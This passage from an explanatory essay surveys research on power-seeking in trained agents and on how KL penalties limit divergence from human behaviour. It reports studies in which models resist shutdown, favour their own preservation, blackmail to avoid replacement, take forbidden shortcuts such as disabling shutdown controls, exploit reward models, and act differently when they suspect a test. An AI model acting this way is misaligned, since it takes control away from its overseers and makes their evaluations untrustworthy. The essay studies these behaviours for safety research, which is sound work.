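An agent that is hard to redirect by changing its reward may also be less useful. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere doesn't help. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the designer makes the sword worth more than a key in the first. Turner and Tadepalli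 speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

A strong penalty also makes a capable algorithm less retargetable. Suppose a designer wants Pac-Man to get the cherry and assigns utilities of 10 to the cherry, 5 to the apple and 0 to death. With the reference policy that usually dies, the agent gets the cherry 26% of the time at β = 5, 83% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 1. As with the quantilizer's cap, a strong penalty greatly reduces the agent's success because the reference policy rarely does what the designer wants.

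### From most goals to the goals training produces

The theorem counts utility functions, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce any of them. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems leave out the choices designers make. If a good reward function has many bad permutations, it follows only that designers should use some judgment, and it takes a separate argument to show that they will find it hard to choose well.

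*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later paper by Thorstad, illustrates the point with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. The paper also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favor going to Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

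In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited claim. Tarsney uses randomly generated goals to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, and assumes that every permutation of a utility function is equally likely. An agent that maximizes expected utility is then more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so this comparison often can't rank them. Tarsney expects the comparison to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

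Tarsney's proof relies on the fact that an extra option never makes a maximizer worse off. This fails under a KL penalty, because adding a poor option that the reference policy sometimes takes lowers the state's soft value. An agent penalized for diverging from human behavior may therefore prefer a position with fewer options, even if the other position offers all of the same options.

### Krakovna and Kramar's extension

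Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the power-seeking argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that its behavior in training was optimal for that goal. Many reward functions meet this condition, and Krakovna and Kramar call them the training-compatible goal set. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so permuting those rewards gives another member of the set.

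The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or continue. Suppose it would shut down because the shutdown state has a high reward. It can collect that reward only once, but it may be able to return to some other state repeatedly. If the agent values the future enough, swapping the rewards of the two states makes it continue. With n such states to return to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown (8/9 if there are eight).

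An agent with a lower discount factor γ has fewer states that can compete with shutdown, because a state can do so only if the discounted number of visits to it is more than 1. If the agent first reaches a state on its tenth step and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is 3.9 at γ = 0.9 and 0.13 at γ = 0.7.

The result also assumes that training picks a compatible goal at random, and that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with Krakovna and Kramar's own example, the game CoinRun. Agents trained with a coin at the end of every level still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. If rewards for unseen states were random, we would have little reason to expect such a consistent mistake. Learned goals seem to generalize from training in systematic ways, which a count that treats all compatible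 goals alike leaves out.

Krakovna and Kramar's agent also has no KL penalty. If it used the human-anchored rule to choose in the new state, swapping rewards might not change its choice, just as in Pac-Man at β = 5. But developers compute the penalty only on behavior sampled during training, so it doesn't directly constrain a model in situations that didn't come up in training. Whether the model's behavior stays close to human behavior in those situations depends on how its training generalizes.

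In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study when an agent known not to resist shutdown still behaves that way after its setting changes slightly. In one result, the reward is known. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best return shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

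Their other result needs no reward function and can apply to a language model with fixed weights. It limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the model's inputs move away from those in testing. The result could apply to a model trained with a human-anchored penalty if tests have first shown that the model shuts down reliably. Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns a much larger shift, to a part of the environment that shares no states with training, so the two results don't conflict.

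## How far a KL penalty lets an agent depart from its reference

An agent can regularly do things that people almost never do while its KL divergence from human behavior stays small. This matters for arguments that a human-anchored penalty reduces or redirects power-seeking, because they depend on the penalty keeping the agent reasonably close to what people do.

### The price of a plan

Suppose an agent commits to a plan that the reference follows with probability p, in a setting where each action leads to one definite next state. The log-ratio between the two policies is then always log(1/p), so the penalty is

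β log(1/p)

The KL penalty discourages departures from human behavior but, unlike the quantilizer's cap, sets no hard limit on them. A plan that people follow once in a million tries incurs a penalty of 13.8β, and one they follow once in a billion tries incurs 20.7β, so making a plan a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9β.

In the handover example, people keep control and take the rewarded continuation once in 200 tries, so the KL penalty for committing to that plan is 5.30β, and the reward is 3. The table shows what the best policy does as β falls and its total divergence from the reference in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

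| β | Price of committing to the rewarded plan | Chance of keeping control | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.60 | 0.066 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 5.30 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.685 | 2.92 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.999 | 5.28 |

The KL penalty equals the reward when β is about 0.57, and behavior changes quickly around that point. Halving β from 2 to 1 doubles the chance that the agent keeps control, but halving it again to 0.5 multiplies the chance by five. A designer who had tried only 2 and 1 would have little warning of the larger increase.

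An agent incurs a much smaller KL penalty if it follows a rare plan only some of the time rather than always. If the reference follows a plan in one run in a million, an agent that follows it in 1% of runs incurs a penalty of about 0.08β.

### Per-step and total divergence

The divergences at each step add up over a run, so an average of 0.02 nats per step comes to 20 nats over 1,000 steps. That is enough for the agent to commit to a plan that people would follow once in 485 million tries.

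The agent can concentrate this divergence in one early choice that the reference would be very unlikely to make, then behave as the reference would in the resulting situation. The KL penalty for that choice is the same however long the task lasts, while the reward from it may keep growing.

Cohen and colleagues observed this in a language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained to predict text, wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy, so the agent's divergence measured how far its lines were from what Mixtral would have written for the teacher.

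They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual in RLHF, but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that limits the total divergence in an episode and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

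With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and empty exchanges are so short that many fit into an episode. Mixtral initially gave silence a low probability, so the agent used a large part of its budget on the first few responses. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it added very little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which again used the budget essentially only once. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of that budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

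Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget. This halved the divergence allowed per token but did not make the agent behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty responses stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. They recommend that developers track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

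They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts and choose the better one and the more complex or unpredictable one.

| Comparison | Share judged better | Share judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral, against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent, against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

In this experiment, the agent departed from human behavior but did not seek power. A silent teacher gains no resources or influence and does nothing to avoid being stopped. The study was also small. Cohen and colleagues did seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. But the result counts against the view that the penalty directs an agent toward strategies typical of humans, since the agent found one that teachers don't use and stayed within its KL budget.

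### When the reference is only a prediction of people

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that its reference does with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats away from actual people while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

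This can happen because training penalizes a predictive model heavily for giving too little probability to things people do, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things they never do. If the model gives a probability of one in 22,000 to an action people never take, its average prediction error rises by only about 0.00005 nats. An agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can then take that action every time, even though its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

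Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant in which people act the same way until some event first happens, then maximize the agent's utility function. No amount of data from before the event can rule out this variant. So once the event happens, there is a nearly optimal policy whose divergence from the imitator is bounded by the length of a short program that describes the event, the utility function and a technical term related to the target value. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer can run exactly. It also matters for safety only if near-maximal utility is dangerous and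 the agent can find such a policy. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can exploit simple behavior the imitator hasn't ruled out, but the theorem's policy is simple because it is optimal, while silence is simple for other reasons.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that sometimes asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. Where the hypotheses differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. If the set contains the true description of the person, which holds with high probability under suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL budget measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person, and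 it still rules out any action the person would never take.

Nobody has a practical version of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. It would also need people available to help, although its requests should become rare over time. They don't think KL divergence itself is the problem. If the penalty instead used total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward would become more likely, even if the reference were a perfect copy of a trusted person.

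### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A perfect reference doesn't solve the problem if the reward can be wrong by a very large amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They study the case where the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of it exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

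If the reference's reward exceeds t with probability F(t), the smallest KL penalty for always exceeding t is β log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, this penalty grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t, so a large enough reward outweighs it at any β. Equivalently, the expectation in the soft value, β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) ], is infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues prove that an agent can get an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as one likes. The agent behaves like the reference except in a fraction c/t of runs, in which it gets a reward above t. As t increases, these runs become rarer but their rewards grow in proportion, so the gain in average reward holds steady while the divergence shrinks toward zero. Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and let c be 10. At t = 1,000,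 the agent gets a reward above t in 1% of runs, which raises its average reward by about 15 for a divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

If the probability were e^(−t) instead, this method would require about 10 nats of KL divergence to gain about 10 in reward, even at a very high threshold. With a light-tailed reward, a limit on divergence always limits the gain in reward.

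If true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the measured reward heavy-tailed, these policies achieve no more true utility than the reference in the limit, however high their measured reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. If error and utility are instead independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

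The theorem shows that bad policies with a high measured reward exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are both more likely to grow, and that the resulting behavior might still be useful. They worry more about a fixed limit on divergence, or a coefficient that developers adjust to hold divergence at a target, because an agent that already gets extreme rewards gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its usual work.

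They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, and the smaller model's were approximately normal on random text. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to interpret. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing useful to an agent, since using the best result in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search wasn't exhaustive, so they couldn't rule out rarer and more extreme scores.

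Light tails don't fully explain why RLHF works, because the errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of quality. A bounded reward rules out the extreme case, but it can misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Bounding its reward would remove any reason to care about very large gains or losses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that a stricter divergence than KL can limit how much average reward the agent gains. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed budget on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 (order 1 is KL) provides such a limit. They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10. With the KL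 penalty, a higher training reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from a stronger reward model. The relationship was steadier with higher-order penalties. They chose these rewards as a stress test and acknowledge that common reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

An agent can also end up far from the reference without making an unusual choice. Suppose it makes 1,000 small decisions, each adding or removing one unit of responsibility. People add a unit half the time, and the agent does so 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision, and at β = 1 an extra reward of 0.41 for adding a unit causes it. After 1,000 decisions, the agent is about 200 units ahead on average. People would usually finish within about 60 units of where they started, and would get 200 ahead less than once in a billion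 tries.

The total divergence is again 20 nats, so the arithmetic is the same as for the silent teacher. The teacher used most of its budget early, while this agent uses a little at each step, so a monitor that looked at one decision at a time would have little to detect.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated controller that gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Under a penalty on its actions, the controller learned to give only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference did, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

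They propose a penalty on the occupancy measure instead, which is the discounted share of time an agent spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. They compared the two approaches in four simulated control tasks, training agents on a flawed reward and then measuring the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last two columns use the occupancy of state-action pairs. The χ² divergence is a stricter alternative to KL.

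| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on occupancy | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

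Any of these penalties was much better than none. In the traffic task, where the reference was based on a common model of human driving, cars trained without a penalty blocked highway on-ramps to raise the average speed of traffic. Human drivers hardly ever do this, and even the penalty on actions prevented the collapse in true reward. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalties on actions prevented disaster but didn't meaningfully improve on the reference, while penalties on occupancy did. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method's results at its best coefficient, which would be hard for a designer to choose without observing the true reward.

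The χ² divergence is stricter than the KL divergence. If an agent commits to a plan that the reference follows with probability p, the χ² divergence is 1/p − 1, while the KL divergence is log(1/p). For the rewarded plan in the handover example, these are 199 and 5.3. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that, for language models trained on a fixed set of human preferences, KL regularization is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its learned reward. They prove better guarantees for a method based on χ² divergence.

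Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the occupancy penalty. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one on the states and actions that the reference visits. If the agent visits only states and actions that the reference sometimes visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ measured gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

where both gains are relative to the reference and in standard deviations of the respective reward. At a correlation of 0.8, the measured gain has to exceed 0.6 times the square root of the χ² divergence before it guarantees any true gain. They show that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee in general.

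Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this method still trains the agent on one particular flawed reward, so it gives a weak guarantee against the worst reward with the same correlation. They train the agent against that worst case instead and get better worst-case returns in five environments. Their analysis also shows that any correlation measured on the reference's behavior provides no information about where the reference never goes, and the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

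An occupancy penalty seems better suited to limiting power than a penalty on actions, because power depends on the states an agent can reach. It would heavily penalize an agent for holding far more responsibility than people usually do, even if the agent had gained it gradually and each step had been ordinary. However, none of these experiments measured power, and an occupancy penalty would still permit positions of power that people often hold.

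For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing divergence in actions is the same as penalizing divergence in occupancy if we treat the whole response as one action. In that setting, Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the χ² and KL divergences. The true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 without a penalty. They expected the choice between actions and occupancy to matter once developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

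### The size of the penalty in language-model training

Experiments with language models give mixed results on how much an ordinary KL penalty helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a model trained on a standard reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was designed to score unfamiliar responses conservatively.

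In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty did not stop a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from exploiting the AI judge used to train it, which scored answers without reasoning first. The model exploited this judge in much the same way at every penalty weight they tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and it did poorly with a stronger judge each time. They trained their main models without the penalty, as some other developers do.

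These results need not conflict, since the studies used different reward models and a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which derives the highest reward attainable at each level of divergence, also associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking. But a larger penalty can also reduce exploration. When *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) increased the coefficient for a model with 1 billion parameters, the model stayed closer to its reference but explored less. According to the paper, the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. This is true in the sense that the penalty treats harmful and useful departures the same if they are equally unlikely under the reference.

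The distance also depends on whether the reference stays fixed. Developers sometimes replace it during training with the current model, which resets the penalty to zero. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), training in k such stages with coefficient β should lead to the same best policy as a single stage with coefficient β/k, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again. In the handover example at β = 1, the agent keeps control 13% of the time after one stage, 68% after two and 99.9% after four. No stage moves it more than 1 nat from that stage's reference, but after four stages it is 5.28 nats from the human-imitation policy.

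In the paper's experiments, training with resets reached roughly the reward this calculation predicts. The true reward was significantly higher than in single-stage training. The paper attributes this difference to the course of training rather than the final optimum. A developer could therefore have a good reason to reset the reference, even though each reset weakens the connection to human behavior.

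## How much power-seeking a human-imitation policy already contains

A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies, and the reward can then amplify them. In the second version of the handover example at β = 1, training multiplies the odds of keeping control by 2.9, whatever the starting odds. If the reference policy keeps control 1% of the time, the trained agent does so 3% of the time. A reference rate of 20% becomes 42%, and 50% becomes 74%. The example's 5% reference rate was invented, so we need to know how often real reference policies seek power.

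### Predictors and the characters they imitate

One view is that a pure predictor has no reason to seek power. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text somebody else wrote, and each update treats the preceding text as fixed. A model could in principle make its later predictions easier by writing something repetitive now or by getting more computing power. Training never rewards this, because the model's outputs don't change the text it has to predict. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern agents that choose actions for their consequences, so they give no reason to expect power-seeking here.

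A good predictor also imitates people who want power. If the context is a speech by an ambitious politician or a story about a rebellious robot, the likely next words are ambitious ones, and they can have real effects if the model's outputs control something. In Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to a character in a generated story both before and after that later training.

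The two claims are compatible. The first rules out seeking power in order to predict better, while the second is about what happens when a developer samples from the predictor and uses the samples as actions. The second claim, the objection, matters here because a KL penalty uses the probabilities from which those samples are drawn.

Imitating characters can also reduce the KL penalty for sustained power-seeking. Suppose an agent faces ten handover decisions in a row and earns a reward of 3 only if it keeps control every time. Under one reference policy, everyone keeps control 5% of the time, independently at each decision. Under another, 5% of people always keep control and the rest never do. Both would score 5% on a test with a single decision, but the first keeps control all ten times in about one in 10 trillion episodes, and the second in one in 20. At β = 1, an agent anchored to the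 first keeps control throughout in about two episodes in a trillion, and an agent anchored to the second does so in 51%. The second agent incurs the penalty for an ambitious character at the first decision and can then stay in character without further penalty, much as Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher did.

### What models said about their goals

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early attempt to measure such tendencies. Language models wrote the test questions, which made up 154 datasets, and crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. In one question, the model was told that its company planned an overhaul that would turn off its processes and might erase its memories, and it had to choose whether it felt fine about the plan. Other questions covered resources, keeping one's goals and human oversight.

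Pretrained models already tended to choose answers that favored self-preservation and similar goals, and the tendency grew with model size. Perez and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason this way from human-written text. RLHF strengthened the tendency. The 52-billion-parameter pretrained model mostly leaned the same way as its RLHF counterpart, but its answers were closer to chance.

The direction of change also fits the reweighting rule. Of the 53 behaviors Perez and colleagues tested, neuroticism was the only one where the RLHF model went against the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Flattery was already present in the reference policy. The largest models matched the user's stated view on philosophy questions more than 90% of the time, and the rate was similar without RLHF.

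But RLHF also made the model agree more with statements expressing agreeableness and conscientiousness, and much less with Machiavellian and narcissistic ones. When the model objected to shutdown, it often said that being off would prevent it from being helpful. These objections seem to have come with the helpful character that the developers wanted.

These answers are weak evidence of how a model would act. Choosing an option on a questionnaire has no consequences for the model, which may simply give the answer that an AI in a story would give. The same RLHF model also confidently answered that it could use the internet and see images, when it could do neither, so its descriptions of itself were unreliable. Perez and colleagues argue only that a model may act on such goals if it states them, especially as part of its step-by-step reasoning.

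### How pretraining text sets the starting point

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the reference policy itself by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters and varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was aligned, and the other would help with many possible goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the second kind. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and described AIs in situations like those in the article questions, but not the textbook questions.

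| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would score 50%, so the 45% doesn't show a strong preference for power, and models this small may have misread some scenarios. The differences between rows are more informative. Tice and colleagues changed only the training text about AI and left the text about human behavior the same. When a model plays an AI assistant, it apparently draws on what people have written about AIs, including science fiction and warnings from safety researchers. A policy that imitates human writing may therefore seek either more or less power than the people who wrote it.

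These differences would persist after KL-penalized training. If the misaligned action earned 1 more unit of reward than the aligned one at β = 1, the article rates of 45%, 31% and 9% would become 69%, 55% and 21%.

Tice and colleagues also gave every model the same fine-tuning, first supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the KL-regularized objective to pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. The model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, so a worse reference model doesn't always lead to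 a worse final model.

The effect may not persist after heavier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained two copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on the aligned documents and the other on the misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar behavior overall.

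OpenAI also tracked the models during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Their scores improved on every conversation test except one about self-preservation, in which a model that faces replacement can blackmail someone. The post doesn't report whether the training included a KL penalty.

### Selfish choices after training

*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* is the most direct test of whether training on a narrow reward makes a model more selfish on other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximize a model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model learned to defect against a cooperative opponent. They then tested it on other tasks, including a narcissism questionnaire and the dictator game, where a player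 decides how much of a sum to give away. Its choices were consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

Jiao and colleagues give no effect sizes in their abstract and don't say there whether they used a KL penalty. If they did, the result would show selfishness spreading despite the penalty; otherwise, it would show only what a penalty would have to prevent.

In other training experiments, the learned behavior spread less or changed in a different direction. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to exploit flaws in its tasks but showed little change in behavior elsewhere. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning among several agents in a social dilemma is enough to make cooperation fail. An algorithm that accounts for how an agent's behavior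 affects its opponents' learning instead produced tit-for-tat, which cooperates but resists exploitation. A reward for winning therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an agent becomes selfish.

Comparisons of released models cover more systems but control for less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models, each with a reasoning counterpart from the same developer, and ran each game 100 times. In its public goods game, four players each decide whether to put money into a pot that is doubled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own contribution.

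| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar gap in a public goods game where players could join an institution that punished free riders. Much of the difference may come from deliberating before answering, rather than from the reinforcement learning that developers use heavily to train reasoning models. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% without any further training. The pretrained model could also deliberate if prompted. Keeping one's money in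 a single game is selfish, but it gives a player no power over anyone.

Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect on self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked each model whether to replace a deployed AI system with a candidate that scored slightly better. They asked twice with the same scores, telling the model once that it was the deployed system and once that it was the candidate. They counted self-preservation when the model favored whichever system it was playing. Across 1,000 scenarios, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B did this 76.6% of the time and the reasoning version 33.2%, although both came from the same pretrained model. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6% to 41.6% when they turned its reasoning on, with no change to its weights.

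Some of this improvement may come from the models recognizing the test. When Migliarini and colleagues told the two larger Qwen models that they were in an evaluation, the reasoning version's rate fell to 19.7%, while the instruction-tuned version's stayed about the same. Test awareness also changes during training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often an open model mentioned that it might be in a test. This was rare after pretraining, common during supervised fine-tuning, much less common after DPO, and common again after reinforcement learning. A comparison between training stages can therefore reflect changes in test awareness as well as any change in behavior outside tests.

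The variation between developers is larger than either effect. Among the 23 models that Migliarini and colleagues tested, self-preservation ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgment, since in a separate test Claude also agreed to give way to models with worse scores. But the choice of model would matter a great deal if a developer used one as the reference for further training.

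### What agents do when they can act

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, determined what agents had done by checking the files and settings they left behind. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules in most versions. For example, an agent short of cloud credits could request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another task, an agent could disable the controls about to shut down a training run. The agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these.

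The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure couldn't succeed. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. An office worker under pressure might take many of the same shortcuts, as we would expect if training amplifies routes that humans typically take. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had no pretrained versions for comparison, so their results can't show whether training added the behavior or the reference already contained it.

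Rates can be far higher in other settings. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate depended on the model, the clarity of the instruction, and where it appeared. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where researchers had reported such resistance. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and the resistance disappeared when the model was told that allowing shutdown took priority. People also prioritize tasks over unclear instructions, so this kind of behavior doesn't require a drive to survive.

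### The reference policies now in use

In practice, the reference is usually a fine-tuned model rather than a pure imitator of people. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), for example, a model first learned to imitate bargaining demonstrations, and the resulting policy became the reference for reinforcement learning. The penalty weight was 0.05 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.005 for one with 14 billion.

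Those weights are small. The main reward, the agent's share of the gains from a deal, ranged from 0 to 1. If the weights applied directly to that reward, a difference of 1 could multiply the odds of a behavior by e²⁰, or about 485 million, for the smaller model and by e²⁰⁰ for the larger one. The actual limits are hard to state because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares rewards within groups of attempts. Still, penalties this weak would rule out very little that the reward strongly favors.

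Much recent training uses no KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how practice has changed. The first work on RLHF for language models adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Developers later moved to a small fixed value, such as 0.05 in the open-source training code open-instruct, and many who train reasoning models have dropped the penalty. A program usually checks these models' answers, and it is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so developers have less need of a penalty to keep the model from producing nonsense.

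Developers are also dropping the penalty from agent training. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's team tested a small penalty while developing TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0.

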